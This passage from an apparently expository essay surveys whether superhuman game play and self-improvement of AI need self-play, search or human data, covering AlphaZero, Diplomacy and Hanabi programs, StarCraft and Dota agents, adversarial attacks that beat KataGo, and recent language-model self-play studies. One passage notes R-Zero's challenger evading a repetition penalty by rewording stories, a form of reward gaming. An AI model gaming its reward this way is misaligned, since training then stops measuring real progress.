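Bhaskar and colleagues went further with QUEEN, a small model of about 4 billion parameters that can explain its moves. They connected a language model to one of Leela's chess networks, then trained it with a version of AlphaGo Zero's training cycle that works in words. QUEEN analyses the positions after three promising moves, a second language model merges the analyses into an explanation of the original position, and QUEEN learns to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish filters out bad moves. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's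 rating rose from 1782 to 2697, almost the median grandmaster's rating.

QUEEN needed the chess network, at least with this training. Without it, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514, which Bhaskar and colleagues assign to a model that loses every game. So QUEEN's strength depends on Leela's self-play and Stockfish's search, even though it uses no search tree when it plays. Gemini's rating of 2201 is more interesting for the debate about scale, because a general model reached it by reasoning in writing. But that rating is still far from superhuman, and outsiders cannot tell what chess practice Gemini's training included.

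### Which ingredients superhuman play has needed

In the table, "superhuman" refers to ordinary play and does not mean that a program has no weaknesses someone could exploit.

| System | Human data or knowledge | Self-play | Search | Rules supplied to the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Hand-written scoring of positions | No | In play | Yes | Beat the world chess champion |
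| AlphaGo (2016) | Expert games | Yes | In play | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol at Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | None about Go beyond the rules | Yes | In training and play | Yes | Superhuman at Go |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | None about Go beyond the rules | Yes | In training | Yes | Slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui |
| AlphaZero | None beyond the rules | Yes | In training and play | Yes | Superhuman at chess, shogi and Go |
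| MuZero (board games) | None | Yes | In training and play | Only the legal moves in the actual position | Superhuman at chess, shogi and Go |
| R2D2 (Atari) | None | No | None | No search | Median score about 19 times that of human testers |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Positions from human games | No | In Stockfish, which evaluated the data | Yes, in Stockfish | 2895 online against people, 2299 against programs |
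| DeepNash | None | Yes | None | No search | Top three on a Stratego site |
| Generals.io program | None | Yes | None | No search | Beat the two strongest humans |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Training text | Unknown | In written reasoning | Only what it learned | About 2201 at chess |

Deep Blue shows that superhuman play doesn't require self-play, and AlphaGo Zero shows that it doesn't require human games. MuZero shows that a program can search without having the rules inside its search. The Generals.io program shows that superhuman play doesn't always require search, although every chess and Go program in the table that beat the best humans was searching when it did so.

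The weaker claim, that a superhuman player needs either self-play or search, has no counterexample among the two-player board games in the table. At Atari, R2D2 used neither and far outscored the human testers, though those testers were not champions and most of the games have no thinking opponent. The closest to a counterexample in board games is the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which uses neither but learned from a program that searched. A future network could presumably copy a superhuman player well enough to become superhuman itself, but someone would first have to produce that player, and nobody has done so in chess or Go without search.

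## Games where self-play alone fell short

Chess, Go and shogi suit self-play unusually well because they have two players, no cooperation and few enough legal moves for a search to consider them all. Games with partners or far more options are a harder test of whether self-play is sufficient, as are opponents trained to find a program's weaknesses.

### Diplomacy without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can hold its position, move or support another unit, including another player's. Only one player can win outright, but it is very hard to win without allies. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

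In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players would average 14.3% each, its results depended on who else was playing. The main comparison was with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

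| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| A program that learned from human games, then self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA was evidently not a weak player, since SearchBot did terribly against six copies of it. The likely explanation is that each group had its own conventions. Suppose two allies want to attack a province that both their armies can reach. One must attack while the other supports, and either arrangement works if both players expect it. If each supports the other, nobody attacks. The two DORAs were trained the same way and differed only in their random starting points, yet they did badly when they played together.

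More computing power would not solve this problem. The rules of Diplomacy allow many workable conventions, so a program cannot deduce which ones people use by playing itself for longer.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

Starting from human games helps, but a program can drift away from human conventions as self-play continues. To prevent this, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, made drifting costly. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Let τ be its policy. Each player in self-play then chooses a policy π to maximise

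u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

where u(π) is the expected score, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the price of moving away from human play. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best π gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(move) × exp(Q(move)/λ)

where Q is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B scores 0.1 more on average. With λ = 1, the program chooses B 11% of the time, hardly more often than people do. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always.

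Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of values of λ but used a low value for its own moves. It therefore predicted fairly human behaviour from others while remaining free to play better than they did. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo rating, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. DORA came 32nd with 13%, close to an equal share among seven players, so pure self-play had produced a mediocre player among humans.

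Self-play was still useful. Another program, trained only to do well against imitations of human players, finished sixth. In a larger set of games among programs, it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

### Why Cicero needed human dialogue

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages between turns. Programs that train only with each other might invent an effective language, but it would almost certainly not be English. So Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, around a language model trained on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

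Before Cicero writes a message, a planning module uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do. It then selects orders for Cicero and desired orders for the recipient of the message. The language model turns this plan into a message. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might ask for that support. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy. Cicero revises the plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

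Self-play taught the planning module how to evaluate positions, again with a penalty for moving away from human play. Simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the researchers relied on human games to show how negotiation affects players' moves. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

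Cicero had to learn from human dialogue because its partners were human. A society of machines could use its own language, but an AGI with the breadth of human ability has to be able to talk to people, and it cannot learn English from self-play alone. Language models learn it from human text before any self-play begins.

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players share a score of up to 25, earned by playing cards of five colours in the right order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and relies on a limited supply of hints from the others. A hint identifies all of the player's cards of one colour or rank.

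Partners who train together can give hints a second, private meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint about blue tells the partner to play the leftmost card, an efficient code that a stranger won't know. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, varying only the random starting point and some details of the network. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, the same colour hint meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other.

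Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, removes arbitrary codes by making them useless in training. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play partners settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time, but two separately trained agents are likely to have settled on different levers. If each chose one of the nine at random, they would average about 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that two strangers can both identify, so it is the best choice even though it is worth less.

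In training, other-play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi those things are the colours. What one player sees as blue, the other may see as red or green, in their cards as well as their hints. A code that depends on blue in particular therefore fails most of the time, while a hint about a card's rank keeps its meaning. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to hint at the rank of a playable card to tell the partner to play it.

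Other-play raised the average score of pairs that had not trained together from 2.52 to 15.32, and barely lowered the score of pairs that had. When the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable, pairs that had not trained together averaged 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play program, averaging 15.75, and one with a standard self-play program, averaging 9.15.

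The human test was small, but it shows that a modified form of self-play can train an agent to be a better partner for people without data from human games. The researchers still had to specify that the colours were interchangeable. Relabelling the colours also doesn't eliminate every private code. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

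In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game, so new strategies are hard to discover. A program that fights well with ground troops will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and by experimenting at random it is very unlikely to find the long series of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

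Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by first training AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning in a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents play against themselves and against past members of the league, especially those that often beat them.
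- Main exploiters play against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

A main agent can choose each past opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent. A larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats 50% of the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

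After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues also measured what each ingredient contributed in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up. From the third row of the table onwards, each row adds an ingredient to the row above.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
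| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| Penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1400 |
| Information about human strategies, with rewards for following them | 1540 |
| Main exploiters | 1693 |
| League exploiters | 1824 |

On the same scale, the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent rated 418, so AlphaStar trained without human data was worse than an opponent meant for beginners. However, each version had limited training, and a much longer run without human data might have done better.

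A separate comparison tested the choice of opponents. Agents that played only the latest versions of themselves rated 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of agents that also played past opponents. But they won only 46% of games on average against their own most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the agents that also played past opponents. They had improved partly by forgetting how to beat strategies they had already faced.

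OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, without imitating human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project began with a one-against-one version and then expanded to full teams. OpenAI Five later beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents. It needed the 45,000 years of play mentioned earlier, roughly 10,000 times as much as a person would get by playing ten hours a day for ten years.

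OpenAI Five shows that a program can master a complex video game without copying human games, but people helped it in other ways. Vinyals and colleagues point out that its designers wrote its rewards by hand, simplified some rules, limited the choice of characters and programmed parts of its behaviour. It also did not have to work with unfamiliar partners, because the same training had produced all five members of its team.

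### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so the guarantee for such games applies in principle, but training can stop far from an equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had trained by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

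In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

The Go program KataGo lost all 1,000 test games against an adversary trained to beat it when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of games. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

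The adversary was a poor player, and the results formed a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People have since used the strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

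DORA had a similar weakness in two-player Diplomacy. It beat top humans but lost 90.5% of the time to a program trained to exploit it. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this is less surprising in a game with simultaneous moves, where a player has to be unpredictable but a program exploiting a fixed opponent doesn't.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and a few tenths of a percent later. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still using rings.

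In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the new defences, they trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained it partly against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. This new program learned from its own self-play and reached the level of top humans.

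| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
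| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, but extra search sometimes helped a lot. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. FAR.AI, which ran the tests, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 simulations.

### Blind spots or a missing concept

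One explanation is that self-play never led KataGo into these positions. Its opponent had the same strengths and habits, so neither side had a reason to build rings or learn to attack them. The vision transformer supports this explanation because it was a different network trained by the same method, and it still had the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

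The other explanation is that the networks never form a general concept of a connected group. KataGo's developer has suggested that they learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large shapes. The failed defences are good evidence for some problem of this kind, because networks trained on many rings could handle those rings but not variants that people find equally easy to defend against. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the developer classified the attack by the separately trained adversary and the attack on the vision transformer as versions of the ring attack.

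The two explanations are compatible. Lack of experience can explain why KataGo had the weakness, but it doesn't explain very well why training on examples failed to remove it. A better test would be to train the same network with another method, such as the one DeepNash used for Stratego, and then attack it. If the ring attack failed, self-play would be the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods as possible defences. They also think that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might work. If it did, the case that the network lacks a concept would be weaker.

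The weakness is also relevant to symbolic reasoning. A short program can follow the connections from stone to stone and count the empty points around a group of any shape. KataGo's search already applies the rules of capture exactly, but it relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo therefore remained vulnerable to its network's errors, even with exact rules and millions of simulations.

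### From one game to another

None of these programs used skill from one game to play another. AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each of its three games. DORA had separate versions for two-player and seven-player Diplomacy. DeepMind trained separate AlphaStar agents for StarCraft's three races, which have different units and buildings. When the publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the tests, DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and tested it only on the four maps that remained.

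This lack of transfer is partly due to design. KataGo's network takes in a Go board and outputs Go moves, so it cannot take a chess position or an algebra problem as input. Its failure to do algebra is therefore little evidence of whether self-play can build general skills. Still, the need to retrain for each game supports Chollet's point that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence. A fair test of transfer needs a system that can attempt both tasks, such as a language model that practises games and then takes a mathematics test.

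## Self-play experiments with language models

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models on games or problems that the models generate themselves, then measured whether they got better at mathematics, science and programming. Many did, some by a lot. It is harder to tell whether they needed self-play to improve, because only some of the experiments compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning of the same model on tasks that people made.

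### How one model sets and solves its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system in which one language model proposes tasks and also solves them, while an ordinary Python interpreter supplies the correct answers. Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver has to work out the missing piece. Take a program that adds up the digits of a number:

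- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 347, and has to predict the output, 14.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 14, and has to find an input. Since 59 is as good an answer as 347, the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and checks that 14 comes out.
- In induction, it sees a short description and some examples, such as 347 → 14 and 20 → 2, and has to write the program. The interpreter tests that program on further examples. This is program synthesis, with a neural network doing the searching.

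Training on deduction and abduction tasks repeats a cycle:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise it records the output.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and the interpreter marks the attempts.
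4. Training rewards the model as solver for correct answers and as proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty. Both rewards adjust the same parameters.

For induction tasks, the model reuses an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The researchers started the cycle with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward for the task is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, unless none succeed, in which case the reward is 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the proposer receives 0.75, and if six succeed, it receives 0.25. It receives nothing if all eight succeed, because the task is too easy to teach anything, or if none do, because the task may be impossible. The solver receives 1 for each correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong answer in the right format. With two correct answers and six wrong ones in the right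 format, its average reward is (2 × 1 − 6 × 0.5)/8 = −0.125. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, and makes above-average responses more likely.

Zhao and colleagues describe the ideal task as moderately difficult, but their formula gives the proposer the highest reward for tasks that the solver hardly ever gets right. A task solved in one of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875. The exact reward may not matter much, since the overall score on tests of mathematics and programming fell only from 46.8 to 45.4 when they trained the solver but not the proposer.

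Most questions don't have answers that an interpreter can compute, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own answers instead. Two copies of a model act as challenger and solver. The solver answers each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match that one. The reward is 0.5 if five out of ten match and 0.1 if nine do. The challenger also loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

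After three rounds, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on general reasoning by 3.81 points. (Qwen is a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, "8B" means 8 billion parameters, and a base model has been trained to do little besides predict text.) Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Diverse* that the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics. They compare R-Zero with other forms of self-play, but not with training on human problems, so these gains show that the method helps but not whether something simpler would have done as well.

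### Practising games and taking a mathematics test

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play in the strict sense, whereas Absolute Zero and R-Zero use it only in the broad sense. One model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker with three cards. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward is the result of the game.

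Training adjusts each result by subtracting the average for the side the model played. If the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2, a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

With the adjustment, 400 steps of training on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0 to 44.5. Its score on one set of American competition problems rose from 42.4 to 61.6, although the training included no mathematics problems. A copy of the model trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model averaged only 39.7. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, one of Google's smaller models, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning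 improved less than with self-play.

Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits that are useful elsewhere. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare two cases, losing one chip by folding or two by calling. A second language model, used as a judge, found this kind of case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games late in training and 71% of the mathematics solutions. This is some evidence that the habit carried over, but the trained model may have learned it from human text and merely started using it more. Models that had already received further training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9 to 25.9, and a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 rose from 60.4 to 61.8.

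SPIRAL also lacked a control model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems. The experiment is good evidence that skill can transfer from games to mathematics, but it provides little evidence about whether training on games improves mathematical skill more than training on mathematics does.

To use more games, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new ones for *GAMESMITH*. The model fills in the rules inside a fixed template, so it can't change the code that assigns rewards or hides information. A model from a different family then writes the same game from the same description, and the researchers discard the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

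Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 64.9, but most of the gain came from copying a larger model's games. The model first learned to copy games played by Qwen3-32B, which is much larger, and this raised its score to 62.5. Self-play with reinforcement learning added the last 2.4 points. When the small model instead copied the large one's solutions to problems with human-checked answers, it reached 60.8. For Mistral-Nemo, a model from another company, training on the solutions worked better than training on the games, with scores of 53.7 and 47.9. These comparisons are between two sets of worked examples, so they are only indirect evidence about self-play.

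### Designing whole environments

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes complete environments in Python, with a state that changes as the solver acts. For example, the program for a word-guessing game picks a secret word, responds to each guess and determines when the game is over. The model also writes a hint, which may describe a good strategy but must not give away the answer. It then plays the game both with and without the hint.

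The designer's reward depends partly on the difference between the solver's average scores with and without the hint. In one game about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. With or without the hint, the solver scores badly on an impossible game and well on an easy one, so the designer earns little for either. A large difference means that the solver could win if it had one more piece of information, which makes the game worth practising. The designer is also rewarded for games that the solver wins about 40% to 60% of the time.

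This experiment has the control that SPIRAL lacked. The researchers trained the same starting models for the same 400 iterations on RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-engineered environments whose difficulty adapts to the learner.

### Self-play against human-made tasks

The table lists the overall scores from *Absolute Zero* and *SPADE*. The papers used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. Where the last column has two figures, they are for two separately trained models.

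| System | Starting model | Before | After self-play | After reinforcement learning on human-made or curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 46.3 and 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 42.4 and 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| SPADE | Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 44.1 | 42.5 |
| SPADE | Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
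| SPADE | Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 58.3 | 53.0 |

Absolute Zero did about as well as training on problems supplied by people when both started from the ordinary Qwen model, slightly worse when they started from Llama, and clearly better when they started from the version of Qwen specialised in code. The models it was compared with came from other teams, which used different training methods as well as different problems, so a gap of a point or two means little. Even so, a model given no problems came close to the 48.6 scored by a model trained on 57,000.

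SPADE had a higher average score than training on human-made environments at every model size, but with the smaller models its lead came from half of the eight tests. Those four were puzzles generated by code, which resemble the games SPADE practised on. On the other four, which covered competition mathematics, science and programming, the two methods scored about the same with the smaller models. SPADE averaged 51.1 against 51.2 with the 4B model and 63.6 against 63.4 with the 8B model. With the 30B model, SPADE also led on these four tests, by 65.1 to 59.8, partly because training on the human-made environments had lowered that model's score from 62.2. SPADE also needs more computing for each iteration, because it has to write the games and play them with hints, so equal numbers of iterations do not mean equal computing.

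At this scale, self-play is one of two methods that work, so it isn't necessary for the kind of improvement these tests measure. It may be the better method for larger models, but the only evidence is a single comparison at 30 billion parameters. Neither experiment tests the main argument for necessity, which is that a system will eventually have nothing left to learn from the problems people can set. The test questions all came from people or from programs that people wrote, and none of these models had come close to exhausting such material.

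### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero data" that Absolute Zero and R-Zero both advertise refers only to the last stage of training. Their starting models had already learned English, Python and a good deal of mathematics from text, most of it written by people. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from random parameters. A language model that started that way would print random symbols and almost never produce a working program for the interpreter to run, so the self-play cycle could not begin.

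The result depends heavily on the quality of the starting model. With Absolute Zero, the coding versions of Qwen gained 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion, while Llama gained 3.2. Before self-play, the 7B coding model scored lower in mathematics than the ordinary 7B model (23.9 against 27.5), but afterwards it scored slightly higher (39.1 against 38.4). Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that coding skill helps a model benefit from self-play. In all of these experiments, self-play added to what the models had already learned from human data, and none shows that it can replace that data.

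SPADE depends on human text even during self-play. Before designing a game, the model reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. Without these documents, the 30B model's best average was 53.5 instead of 58.3.

### Why the gains stall

Li and colleagues report in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 49.1 after three rounds, but the score fell to 42.9 after five, almost exactly where it had started.

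One reason was that many of R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. A language model acting as a judge classified 71% of them as equivalent at first and 84% later. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the challenger can avoid it by changing the story. For example, a question about ten chickens and rabbits with 28 legs and one about ten motorbikes and cars with 28 wheels both reduce to the equations x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28.

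Li and colleagues fixed this by translating each question into a short program that solves it, then penalising programs that resemble any from earlier rounds. With this change, the model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6. The questions also became harder. The untrained model could answer 47.5% of those from the first round but only 39% of those from the fifth.

Without human documents to draw on, SPADE's designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By one measure of diversity, 100 of its games contained only about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents. *R-Diverse* addresses repetition by tracking what the model has already asked, while SPADE mainly brings in outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also uses outside material. It keeps R-Zero's cycle but shows the challenger a few human examples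 and mixes human problems into the solver's training.

Errors in self-made labels are another cause of stalling. If a model answers a question with 12 in 45% of its attempts and with 15, the correct answer, in 35%, a majority vote will usually choose 12. Training then makes 12 more common, so the next vote is more lopsided and the mistake becomes harder to undo. R-Zero is especially vulnerable because its challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver's answers are split, and majority votes are least reliable on those questions.

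In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar pattern in two Qwen mathematics models to such errors. The smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or lowered the scores. An interpreter avoids this problem because it computes correct answers no matter how often the model gets them wrong.

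Essays and advice need a judge instead of an interpreter, usually another model. This works only to the extent that the judge is better at checking than the solver is at solving. Checking is far easier than solving for some problems. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm them takes a moment. For other problems, checking is about as hard as solving. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and it approves 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, then 60% of the approved answers are right, so rewarding approval would not train the model to be correct.

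Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 cases chosen because length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without written criteria, the judges preferred the right answer between 36% and 54% of the time, no better than chance. With criteria, they preferred it 64% to 84% of the time. The judges would presumably do better on ordinary cases, and the test did not measure how well the same models could have answered the questions themselves. Yu and colleagues also found that most published work on self-play with language models keeps to subjects such as mathematics and code, and the test results help explain why. A general intelligence would also have to improve at other subjects, where self-play has achieved much less.

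Models can keep improving even without these remedies. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a model for images and text whose score rose from 50.7 to 54.1 after three rounds of generating its own tasks, and to 56.6 after five. Five rounds is still a very short run compared with AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even a lasting gain might not be a new ability. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty can already solve it in some sense, and reinforcement learning might only make successful attempts more common. If that is all it does, no kind of practice, including self-play, could take a model much beyond what it could learn to do from its training text.

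Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 50% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
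|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than the original model when each gets one attempt, but much worse when each gets a hundred, because it can no longer find a solution that the original occasionally found.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but that the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

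Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that such training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the starting model when both were given many attempts per problem, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

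Part of the disagreement is about what pass@k measures. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A high score at large k can therefore reflect luck as well as ability. Coding problems are harder to solve by luck, because a program has to give the right output on many tests.

Whether an ability is new is also a matter of degree. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but its ability to solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes.

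*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) examines the same limit for self-play. In this experiment, a model practises for one programming problem just before attempting it. The model writes simpler related problems, each with its own reference program, and trains on them. It gets no feedback on whether its attempts at the target problem are correct. One target was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. The model first wrote the easier problem of finding the largest number that divides at least K numbers in the list.

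This practice raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. Choosing the model's most common answer also needs no outside check on correctness, but it helped much less because it fails whenever that answer is wrong. However, practice made almost no difference on problems that the model had previously solved in 10% or fewer of its attempts. The researchers left out problems that the model had failed in all 512 trial attempts, so they did not test whether longer practice could ever lead the model to solve them.

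As of late 2026 the dispute is unresolved, but the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Short training on a narrow range of problems seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it could already do, while longer and more varied training can teach it to solve problems it almost never solved before, at least in subjects where it started out weak. Self-play researchers also take the starting model's limits seriously, and Liu and colleagues list among SPADE's weaknesses that it can't design anything more complex than its starting model can express. Even if *ProRL* is right that reinforcement learning can add abilities, that doesn't make self-play necessary, because its model learned them from existing problem sets and puzzle generators, without setting its own tasks or facing an opponent.

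## Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

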